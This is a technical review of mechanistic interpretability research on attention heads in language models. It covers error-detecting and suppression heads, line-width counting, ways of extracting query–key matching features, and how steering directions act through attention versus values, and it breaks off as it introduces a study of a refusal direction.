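Bertolazzi and colleagues controlled whether the models called a solution valid by changing the outputs of only a few consistency heads. They also copied information from higher layers back into lower ones, and the models then detected errors much better. This supports their explanation that the models miss errors because they check before the result is available. These heads do a simpler job than the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though. A single error in these problems makes two written numbers disagree, so a head can detect it by comparing them. Detecting that 18+6 isn't 23 requires some knowledge of how the three numbers relate.

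### Attending to what doesn't belong

A head can attend more strongly to mismatches than to matches even when it isn't used to check a statement. Luger and colleagues found one in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mostly between places and people. In a text about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", which seemed odd at first because Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player.

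They then wrote texts that each had one item out of place. The head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who did play for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country in the list outside Europe. For a larger test, they generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and placed them all in the same country, though one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other cities.

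Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression and found it in the head's queries and keys. They used short neutral sentences to compute a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. They compared the directions of the resulting vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions.

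- Countries and their own cities had an average similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream.
- After the head's query and key weights, this became −0.47.
- Countries and foreign cities had an average of +0.01 after the same weights.

The head can therefore pick out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the cities that belong, without having to detect that any city is foreign. Softmax then shifts attention to the city whose score wasn't lowered. Suppose the four matching cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. If attention to other tokens is negligible, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention and each of the others gets about 9%, even though none of the scores is positive.

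The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. In one passage, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word "a" doesn't suggest a place, but QK attribution showed that the largest contribution paired a query-side feature for Ivory Coast with a key-side feature for Zambia. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit.

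Luger and colleagues traced the Zambian feature to an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes exactly the features the later head reads. This is K-composition again, as when "Sally" picked up the information that it followed "Aunt". A researcher who looked only at the tokens could not have explained the attention to "a".

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10. Same-set suppression predicts both drops. The median for the 51 other African countries tested was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87. Much of the original attention was therefore specific to Ivory Coast, and suppression of Zambia doesn't account for it. The positive contribution from the Ivory Coast and Zambian features also suggests that the head sometimes increases attention for a particular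 mismatch, instead of only reducing it for matches.

Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does with places, and many of its examples from ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern. They studied where the head attends but didn't trace its output to a particular later feature. The head resembles the discordance heads, but we don't know whether it helps the model notice false statements.

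### Turning on an opposite

Some heads transform the information they move instead of copying it, so attention also determines whether the transformation happens. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it didn't show what reversed the meaning.

An earlier forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, found heads that can do this. Its author listed 54 pairs of opposites and calculated which of the 108 words each head's OV circuit would favour if the head attended to a given word. The best head in Pythia-1b favoured the listed opposite for a little over 60% of the words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as giving "soft" rather than "quiet" as the opposite of "loud". Of 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters,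 11 seemed to have such heads.

The largest eigenvalues of these heads' OV matrices were usually negative, so the heads reverse certain directions. Reversing the direction that separates hot from cold, while keeping the directions for temperature in general, would turn hot into cold and cold into hot. Experiments that manipulated those directions to test this explanation were inconclusive.

A head that turned every "small" into "large" would be harmful in most texts, so something has to control when it attends. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large" on the French prompt, and that "opposite" features on the query side helped direct those heads. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" or words with a similar meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing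 "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

The meaning of "petit" still reached the end of the prompt, presumably through other heads, but it was not reversed. If the model had lost access to "petit", we would expect its wrong answers to be unrelated words. So the "opposite" features seem to control access to the reversal more than access to the word. However, the test covers only one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues think the model combines at least two mechanisms on it.

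### Knowing when a line is full

In the banana and place examples, a head compares the meanings of two words. A head can also compare two quantities, and the later features then depend on how far apart the quantities are.

Many documents, such as emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To continue one correctly, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would bring the line to 51, so the model predicts a line break.

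The model doesn't receive any character counts, since its input is only a sequence of tokens. Attention heads in the first two layers work together to estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. The estimate at each token activates some of ten overlapping features. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. A separate set of features on each line-break token represents the width of the line that has just ended. (At least one of the heads that measure line width also does unrelated jobs.)

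Gurnee and colleagues then found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare the current character count with the line width. The query contains the count, and the key at the previous line break contains the width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. One boundary head's query and key weights raise this maximum to nearly 1 and shift it to pairs where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is almost full.

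This works because the model represents counts along a curve. The real curve twists through about six dimensions, but a circle is enough to show the principle. Place a count of $i$ characters at the angle $\omega i$ and a width of $k$ characters at the angle $\omega k$. If the QK circuit rotates one relative to the other by $\omega \epsilon$, the score is proportional to

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

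The score peaks when $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width, so the same head can work for lines of 50 or 120 characters. With only one dimension, the score would be proportional to $i$ times $k$, so it would keep growing as the line got longer and have no peak near the end.

A single boundary head can't measure the distance to the end of the line precisely enough, because its response rises and then falls as the end approaches. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses several boundary heads whose responses peak at different distances, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. In this case, the combination of heads, rather than any single head's attention, determines which later features activate.

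The first clue to this came from QK attribution. In one example, the strongest pair matched a key-side feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters with a query-side feature for a current count of 35 to 50. Alone, this pair looks like one entry in a lookup table, but Gurnee and colleagues noticed that several such features were often active together and suspected that they were pieces of a curve. Transcoders can break up geometric structures in this way. Here the list of pairs was correct, but it made a much simpler description hard to see.

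The first features to receive the boundary heads' output, called boundary detectors, appear about a third of the way through the model. They become active as the end of the line approaches, regardless of the next word. Much later in the model, break predictors combine this information with the expected next word. In the main example, the break predictor's two largest inputs are a boundary detector and a "say aluminum" feature. The break predictor makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Break suppressors are active when the next word only just fits, and they make a line break less likely.

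Whether the model predicts a line break therefore depends on the length of the next word as well as the output of the boundary heads. With the same amount of attention to the previous line break, the model can predict a break before "aluminum" but not before "tin". It represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so when the two are added, a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. A boundary estimated from averages separated real cases fairly well, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

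To test whether the model uses the character count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count at the last two tokens with other values in three early layers. Editing only six dimensions of the residual stream changed whether the model predicted a line break. Replacing the later estimate of the remaining space also changed the prediction. These edits show that the model uses both quantities, but they don't isolate attention's role, because they change the residual stream that every component reads. The evidence for that role comes more from the weights of the boundary heads and from how their attention changes as the line fills up.

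Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted attention by changing the text. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In files that list changes to computer code, they sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead, which makes sense because a line's count may need to start there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended partly to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

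Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested in the same places had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. The most disruptive sequences mainly came from code, and sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This correlation supports the idea that misdirected attention causes the error. A stronger test would insert "@@" while holding those heads' attention to it at zero, since the inserted characters could also affect the prediction in other ways.

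The model predicts line breaks reliably by the third line, but Gurnee and colleagues did not study how it combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones. It is also unclear how widely the mechanism applies. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) uses a similar set-up with open models and finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

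## Can the matching features be found from a head's weights, queries and keys?

QK attribution needs an SAE at every layer and can only find matches between directions those SAEs have learned. One could instead look for the matching directions in a head's query and key weights and the vectors it receives, because the head computes its attention from these.

Researchers have tried four ways to find the matching features from a head's weights, queries and keys. Two work without SAEs. The other two still use SAE features, but identify what the weights would let a head match on any text, not only on one prompt.

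| Route | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors (Franco and colleagues) | the head's weights, then one run of the model per prompt | pairs of query-side and key-side directions, without labels |
| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | a property chosen in advance, and prompts that vary it | the directions a head uses to match that property |
| Projected SAE features (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*) | the weights and an SAE | a score for every pair of features |
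| Rules (*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*) | SAEs before and after the head, and sometimes sample texts | patterns that turn an output feature on or off |

### Reading directions off the weights

In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ is a table of 768 by 768 numbers, but each head's queries and keys have only 64 entries. The matrix therefore has a rank of at most 64, which means that 64 pairs of directions are enough to describe it completely. A standard technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds such pairs:

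$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_k (x_i^T u_k)\; \sigma_k\; (v_k^T x_j)$$

Each $u_k$ is a query-side direction, each $v_k$ is a key-side direction, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the match between them. The score is in effect a sum over $k$, where each term is the product of $\sigma_k$, the amount of $u_k$ at the querying position and the amount of $v_k$ at the other position. This gives 64 terms to examine, compared with about 600 million possible pairs of SAE features.

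Any matrix has an SVD, though, even one filled with random numbers, so these directions don't have to mean anything. The $u_k$ are also always at right angles to each other, as are the $v_k$, while a model's features usually overlap. Franco and colleagues investigated when these directions would match the features anyway.

They added an attention head to the toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The network had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend to a token when one particular feature was active on the query side and another on the key side. Without the head, the features formed ten pairs, and the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. With the head, the two features it used moved to right angles with all the others. The head's strongest pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features, and none of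 its other singular values was large.

The same thing happened in a larger network with 100 features, where the head had to match 20 pairs. The singular vectors and the features adjusted to each other during training, starting with the pairs that had the largest effect on attention. In a run with four pairs, the first singular vector settled around step 1,500. A second singular vector shifted until about step 4,000, and then its feature moved abruptly towards a right angle with the first feature.

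Franco and colleagues also proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the head should respond only to feature $x_1$ in the query together with feature $y_1$ in the key. The best $W_{QK}$ then has a single pair of singular vectors with a nonzero strength:

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1, \qquad \Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^T$$

$\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum over the key-side features. Each singular vector is its feature's direction, corrected for overlap with other features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, no correction is needed, and the singular vector points exactly along its feature.

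Suppose there are only two query-side features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. The formula gives a singular vector along $(0.6, -0.8)$, which is at right angles to $x_2$, so the head can detect $x_1$ without responding to $x_2$. But the vector's cosine similarity to $x_1$ is only 0.6. When features overlap, a singular vector therefore detects a feature but does not point in its direction. Multiplying the vector by $\Sigma_X$ would recover the feature, but that requires knowing all the other features.

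The full version of the theorem assumes that the target attention comes from a matrix that already has this form, so it proves only that training recovers that matrix and no other. A second theorem covers unevenly spread features, but only if a measure of that unevenness is below 0.5. In SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 small, this measure ranges from about 10 to 55 across layers.

The simulations are more encouraging. Franco and colleagues fixed a set of features, stretched them along a random direction until they were about as uneven as those in GPT-2, and then trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Real features are probably uneven in more complicated ways.

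Alignment was also present in a toy network with RoPE. The network learned to place features whose match shouldn't depend on distance in the slowly rotating pairs of numbers. It placed one pair of features whose match should vary with distance at the frequency that produced the right variation.

### Do real heads use only a few of these directions?

Nobody knows a real model's true features, so they can't be compared directly with the singular vectors. Franco and colleagues instead tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and the singular vectors line up with those features, then a few terms in the score should account for the attention. They call this sparse attention decomposition.

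Because terms that are equal for every token don't affect attention, they divided relative attention (a token's score minus the average of the others) instead of the raw score. Since the score is linear in the key-side vector, the same decomposition works if we subtract the average of the other tokens from $x_j$:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_k (x_i^T u_k)\; \sigma_k\; v_k^T \Big( x_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{m \neq j} x_m \Big)$$

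Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Anything that all of these tokens share cancels out. Relative attention can still be high for a token that gets little attention because one other token scores much higher, so the method is better at explaining why a head attends to a token than why it doesn't.

Franco and colleagues applied it to Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved copies from many points in its training. They used prompts from the indirect object task and looked at heads that earlier research had found important for it. By the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. The heads needed more early in training, so the model seems to learn this sparsity. Most of the relevant heads in GPT-2 small also needed only a few, averaged over 128 prompts. Some heads in both models needed more.

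The sparsity depends on the particular directions of the singular vectors and can't be explained by a few large singular values alone. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, the sparsity disappeared. In the real heads, the largest contributions often came from vectors with some of the smallest singular values. This is the strongest evidence for the singular-vector route.

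The count of one to four probably slightly understates how many terms matter. It is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, and some terms are negative. If the contributions are 5, 3, −2 and −2, the total is 4 and the count is 1, although none of the other three terms is negligible. A separate measure that uses the size of every term showed the same trend during training and the same effect of rotation, so the result doesn't depend on this count alone.

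### Tracing a circuit with singular vectors

Few directions would be of limited use if nobody could tell what they represent or where they come from. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address both questions with a circuit tracer called ACC++, where ACC stands for attention-causal communication. For the query side, it works as follows:

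1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with high attention between them.
2. Split the residual stream at the querying token into the outputs of the embedding and of every earlier head and MLP.
3. Project each of these outputs onto each of the head's query-side singular vectors. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Use gradients to estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight, then remove the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. The candidates removed are the signals that explain the attention.

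The key side works the same way, except that the candidates come from all the tokens competing for attention. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote the signals. Step 4 uses the attention weight after softmax, so a signal counts only if it raises a token's attention relative to the others. An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation instead and treated components and directions separately. On indirect object prompts in Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ reduced the average graph from 7,086 edges to 215.

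Like the attribution method of Chen and colleagues, ACC++ runs the model only once per prompt and needs no SAE. It gives more detail because it identifies a direction within a component's output, not just the component. It also handles models with biases or RoPE by moving the bias or rotation into the token vectors, so that each head still has a single $W_{QK}$.

The traces in GPT-2 small fall into two clear groups, depending on whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence, and one name mover receives markedly different signals in the two groups. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a direction onto "Kelly" that the tracer labels "second item in a parallel pair". One of the S-inhibition heads writes a matching signal at "to", and the name mover then attends to "Kelly".

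This suggests that the S-inhibition signal works at least partly by raising the score of the correct name when that name comes second. This also fits the earlier SAE evidence that the model tracks a name's position relative to "and". When the correct name comes first, the signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". In Pythia-160M, the groups depend more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names.

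The labels are fairly weak evidence. A language model wrote each label from texts on which the signal was strong, and a language model then judged whether the label fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing requires only a statistically significant difference, so a vague label can pass. The largest model had the lowest rate, which is not promising for even larger models.

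The traces also have a gap wherever an MLP writes a signal. In the ACC++ trace of Gemma-2 2B on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an MLP adds a signal at "is" that makes a later head attend to "Dallas". The trace doesn't show which features led the MLP to write that signal. Transcoders were designed to identify such features, so combining them with ACC++ might work well.

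### Starting from a property

Singular vectors come without labels. Lee and colleagues instead choose a property first and then look for the directions that a head uses to match it.

For each query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that matches the query on the chosen property and another, $k^-$, that doesn't. Ideally, the two keys are alike in every other way. They then average over many examples:

$$\Delta C = E[\,q\,(k^+)^T\,] - E[\,q\,(k^-)^T\,]$$

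Each average is a table of how strongly each entry of the query goes together with each entry of the key. Subtracting one table from the other cancels whatever the two kinds of key have in common and leaves the part due to the match, which Lee and colleagues call the contrastive covariance, $\Delta C$. The SVD of $\Delta C$ gives pairs of query-side and key-side directions for the property. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the sum of its squared entries is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

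Lee and colleagues first tried this on small attention heads whose task was to find the token that matched a query on two hidden variables. As long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each. Swapping only the parts of two tokens' keys that lay in those dimensions moved all the attention from one token to the other.

They then studied filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the kind that attend to the fruit in a list when the prompt asks for the fruit. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, $\Delta C$ had rank 1. It is tempting to conclude that each category is a single direction, but the set-up makes this result likely in any case. All the queries behind the "fruit" table ask for fruit. If they otherwise vary independently of the keys, then

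$$\Delta C = E[q]\,\big(E[k^+] - E[k^-]\big)^T$$

which has rank 1 however many dimensions the head uses to represent fruit.

Lee and colleagues' intervention is more informative. They took two items, one in the requested category and one outside it, and swapped the parts of their keys that lie in the span of the five category directions. Attention shifted towards the item outside the category, much more than when they swapped five random dimensions. Sharma and colleagues had already redirected attention by swapping whole keys, and this experiment shows that a small part of the key produces much of the effect. Some of the attention stayed on the first item, so the five directions don't contain everything the heads use.

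The second study, on binding, used prompts that listed nine objects and the boxes they were in, such as "the jam is in box Z", and then asked about one object. Lee and colleagues examined nine heads that often attended to the correct box. They looked for the directions for order by comparing the box at the correct position in the list with boxes at other positions, and for the directions for word identity by changing which object the question asked about.

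Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten. These ranks are more meaningful than those for categories, because the queries vary in the property under study. Swapping either the order part or the word-identity part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

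Most earlier evidence on binding came from replacing the whole residual stream at the last token. Lee and colleagues changed only the keys, and their results show directly that order and word identity help determine where these heads attend.

They also divided the attention score itself, by splitting the query into a part for order, a part for word identity and a remainder:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(q_{order} + q_{word} + q_{rest})^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

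In Lee and colleagues' example, word identity contributed more than order to the scores, and one of the wrong boxes scored somewhat higher because of its place in the list. The remainder also made a visible contribution, but it's hard to tell how much this matters because any part of it that is equal for all the boxes cancels in the softmax. The split also depends on which part is removed first. Lee and colleagues removed the order part first, so anything the two parts have in common counts as order.

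The main weakness of this approach is that it finds only the properties a researcher thinks to test, and leaves any others in the remainder. Anything that reliably accompanies the chosen property can also end up in $\Delta C$. Lee and colleagues could hold everything else fixed in the small heads, but in a real prompt, fruits may differ from the other items in ways besides being fruit. The researchers also point out that the features a person would choose may not be the ones the model uses. Some of their small heads split one hidden variable into several independent parts.

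### What could a feature match?

SAE features don't have to be chosen in advance, and they come with at least tentative labels. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* examines what role each feature could play in attention, from the weights alone. For the features at one layer of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, it computes the query and key that each feature would produce in every head of the next layer. It then applies softmax as if the text had one token for every feature in the dictionary.

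A query specialist is a feature that gives more than 95% of its attention to ten key-side features in at least one head. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention from each of the ten query-side features that attend to it most. In Gemma-2 9B, 54% of features were query specialists and 6% were key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The number of specialists in the Gemma models alternately rises and falls from layer to layer. These models alternate between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, so the pattern probably reflects the model and not just the SAE. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't alternate in this way, doesn't show the pattern.

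The paper also reports that involvement in attention peaks in the middle layers. This is less convincing because it is based on each query-side feature's average score over all key-side features. That average does not affect the softmax output, as the paper notes when explaining why the averages for Llama are almost all negative. The variation from key to key, which Chen and colleagues use, would be a better measure.

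In the Gemma models, features that clearly promote a particular group of words tended to have lower attention scores than other features. In Llama's early layers, features that recognize particular input words showed the opposite pattern. If the Gemma pattern holds more widely, some of the features that matter most for routing could be the hardest to label.

### Rules for turning a feature on and off

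A table of query-key weights shows where a head could look but not what would follow. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* adds the OV circuit. Its authors trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and then tried to describe each output feature with rules about the features going in. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Skip-gram rules.** One output feature in the first layer turns on at "then" if "If" came earlier.
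- **Absence rules.** Another turns on at "com" if "://" came earlier, as in a web address, but not if "twitter" did.
- **Counting rules.** A third tends to be more active the more often "games" has appeared.

The absence rule is a real example of suppression by competition. The query-side feature for "com" matches "twitter" a little more strongly than "://" (0.097 compared with 0.079), but "://" contributes 0.119 to the output feature, while "twitter" contributes almost nothing (−0.007). When "twitter" is in the text, it therefore suppresses the output feature by drawing attention away from "://". We would be unlikely to notice this by reading the texts on which the output feature is most active, because "twitter" is missing from them.

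Such distractors seem to be common. The researchers found a candidate distractor for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for a larger share in later layers. In texts that fitted a skip-gram rule, the output feature was less active on average if the distractor was also present. Adding the distracting word to the start of a text lowered the activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. But any extra word takes some attention, so comparing the distractor with neutral words would make this a stronger test.

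For most output features, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe the feature reasonably well. That is a manageable list for one feature, but each head's SAE has 2,048 features, so a whole head could need as many as 200,000 rules. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted less well. Adding absence and counting rules would make the lists even longer.

The method also assumes that the feature that attracts a head's attention is the one the head carries. This is true of "If … then" but not of many of the interesting cases of routing. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a feature for names of aunts and uncles attracts the attention, and features for "Sally" provide the content. A search that starts with the carried features would easily miss the feature that attracts attention. The researchers acknowledge this problem and give the example of a head that finds the previous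 word by its position and copies its meaning.

### When features outnumber dimensions

A head in GPT-2 small compares queries and keys in 64 dimensions, while the SAE dictionary used for the rules has 24,576 features. If a head has to distinguish more matches than it has dimensions, some matches must share dimensions.

Franco and colleagues tested this in the toy network by giving a head five dimensions and up to ten pairs of features to match. The pairs with the highest target scores each had their own singular vector. The pairs with the lowest all shared the vector with the smallest singular value, so the head could confuse features from different pairs. In Pythia-160M, the largest contributions to attention often came from some of the smallest singular values. If real heads share dimensions as the toy head did, the vectors that matter most on a prompt may be among those that several pairs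 share.

Contrastive covariances have the same limit. When the two hidden variables together needed more dimensions than the small head had, the method no longer recovered the right numbers, and parts of one variable interacted with parts of the other. Lee and colleagues think softmax makes this compression possible, because a head only has to give the right token the highest score and doesn't have to get every score right. They leave open how often this happens in real models.

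Projected SAE features have a different problem, because their scores can depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose one feature gives a match a score of 8. If a larger dictionary splits it into two features with the same direction and half the length, each gives a score of 4, and both may fall below the threshold for a specialist. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* suggests this is one reason Llama 3.1 8B has so few specialists, since its dictionary is twice as large as the one for Gemma-2 9B. Twice as many features also compete in the simulated softmax.

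### Do the weights predict behaviour on real text?

In the simulated softmax, each feature competes with every other feature in the dictionary, at least 16,000 of them, whereas perhaps a few hundred are active in a real text. A feature could therefore be classed as a query specialist because of a match that almost never occurs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* checks this by removing specialists from the model's residual stream and measuring the effect on attention in the next layer.

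Thirty-five tests on Gemma-2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B compared the effect of removing a specialist with the effect of removing a feature that was neither a specialist nor a hub. Each test used up to 100 such pairs. The two features in a pair were active at the same token, in the text on which the specialist was most active, and their directions in the SAE had almost the same length.

| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
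|---|---|---|
| What they measured | change in the head's attention pattern at that token | change in the average attention from later tokens |
| Median ratio to the comparison feature | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Larger effect than the comparison feature | 93% to 100% of pairs | 88% to 98% of pairs |

The comparison behind these large ratios may not be fair. The experiment removes a vector equal to the feature's direction times its activation, but the researchers matched only the length of the direction. The specialist is at its most active on the chosen text, while the comparison feature only has to be active there at all. If the specialist is ten times as active, removing it subtracts a vector ten times as long.

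This could account for much of the difference. KL divergence, the measure used for query specialists, grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a tenfold difference in activation alone would give a ratio of about 100, which is the typical value in the paper. The measure for key hubs grows roughly in proportion to the change, which would give a ratio of about 10, near the lower end of the range. Removing vectors of equal length would show how much of the effect is due to the feature's role.

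Key hubs also had small absolute effects. Removing one changed the average attention from later tokens by 0.0001 to 0.003. That average covers dozens of tokens, so a hub could still strongly affect attention from one or two of them. The experiment shows that these features can affect attention on real text, but it only weakly supports using the weights to tell which features matter most.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* allows a more direct comparison between weights and text, because it ranks the candidate rules in two ways. The first uses only the weights and multiplies the strength of the match by the amount carried. The second uses gradients on a small set of texts to estimate how much each rule affects the output feature. With the same number of rules, the second ranking found more of the cases where the feature was active, but it also gave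 more false alarms. Using the weights alone therefore seems to give some rare matches a high rank.

Even the better scores come from an easy test. The positive examples were the texts on which a feature was most active, and the negative examples were random texts on which it was inactive. A set of rules that never predicted any activity received a perfect score for precision. Near misses would be much harder. For example, the skip-gram rule predicts that the feature will be active on a web address containing "twitter", but the head does not activate it.

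## Does an added direction act by moving attention or by changing what is carried?

Adding a direction to the residual stream changes a head's queries, keys and values at once. If a later feature then switches on, the head may be attending to a different token, or it may be carrying different information from the same token. We can't tell which from the head's weights alone, because that depends on how much the queries, keys and values each change on a real text.

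### Four runs of one head

A head's output depends only on its attention pattern and its values, so we can compute it for every combination of old or new pattern with old or new values. In the earlier three-token example, raising token 2's score by 3 increased the downstream feature's input from 0.32 to 2.12. Suppose the same direction also changes token 2's value, so that the token would contribute 4 to the feature instead of 3 if it received all the attention.

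| | Old values (token 2 carries 3) | New values (token 2 carries 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old attention (0.11 on token 2) | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| New attention (0.71 on token 2) | 2.12 | 2.82 |

The total change is 2.50. New attention alone adds 1.80 and new values alone add 0.11. The remaining 0.60 is an interaction, which arises because the extra attention goes to a token that now carries more. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.) In general, if the attention weights change by $\Delta A_j$ and the contents by $\Delta c_j$, the feature's input changes by

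$$\sum_j \Delta A_j\, c_j + \sum_j A_j\, \Delta c_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta c_j$$

where the terms are routing, content and interaction, in that order.

Freezing experiments start instead from the run with the added direction and restore one part to its original state. In this example, restoring the old attention removes 96% of the change, and restoring the old values removes 28%. These add up to more than 100% because each includes the whole interaction between attention and values. If we start from the original run and add only one part, the new attention alone produces 72% of the change and the new values alone produce 4%. A percentage like this means little unless we know which run the experiment started from.

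The downstream feature's threshold can exaggerate the difference further. The feature needs an input of 1, so it is off in both runs with the old attention and on in both runs with the new attention. Someone who only checked whether the feature was active would conclude that the values made no difference.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide an interaction. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. In our example, attention contributes 1.80 if it changes first and 2.40 if it changes second, so its share is 2.10. The values' share is 0.41.

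Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, apply this to queries, keys and values separately. They take two contrasting prompts and compute each head's output eight times, with its queries, keys and values each coming from one prompt or the other. For each combination, they measure how far the output points towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. If $S_{QK}$ is the result when the queries and keys come from the original prompt and the values from the contrasting one, and so on, the share of the queries is

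$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}(S_Q - S_\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac{1}{3}(S_{QKV} - S_{KV})$$

The three shares add up exactly to the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts, measured along the answer direction.

For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, queries had the largest share in the name movers, and keys had the largest share in the S-inhibition heads. The name-mover result fits the earlier path-patching experiments.

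The shares are still a convention. If a match appears only when both the query and the key change, the formula gives each change half the credit, although neither would have produced the match alone. Some of the eight combinations also never occur in the model, since they pair queries from one text with keys from another. Saurez and colleagues looked only at the last token and ignored normalization when tracing connections between heads. Their shares describe differences between prompts, so we would need to repeat the eight runs with and without an added direction to learn how steering works.

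### A direction added at every position

Many steering methods add the same vector $u$ to the residual stream at every token. Leaving normalization aside, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j A'_{ij}\, W_{OV}\,(x_j + \alpha u) = \sum_j A'_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j + \alpha\, W_{OV}\, u$$

where $A'_{ij}$ are the new attention weights. As with a vector added directly to the values, the last term is the same whatever the attention pattern is. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, call $W_{OV}\,u$ the steering value vector of the head.

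In the three-token example, suppose the direction adds 1 to what *every* token carries, so the contents become 1, 4 and 1. The feature's input is then 1.32 with the old attention and 3.12 with the new. The change in contents adds exactly 1 in both cases, so there is no interaction. The earlier interaction of 0.60 arose because the direction changed only token 2's content.

Normalization changes this slightly because it divides each token's vector by its own size $r_j$. The term becomes $\alpha \sum_j (A'_{ij}/r_j)\, W_{OV}\, u$, so attention can now affect the strength of the steering value vector but not its direction.

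A uniform addition can therefore act through the values unless the OV circuit cancels the direction. Its effect through attention is less certain, because it depends on how differently the changed query matches the various keys.

### Freezing attention under a refusal direction

Cheng and colleagues measured how much each route matters for a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and added the direction at every token position from one chosen layer.

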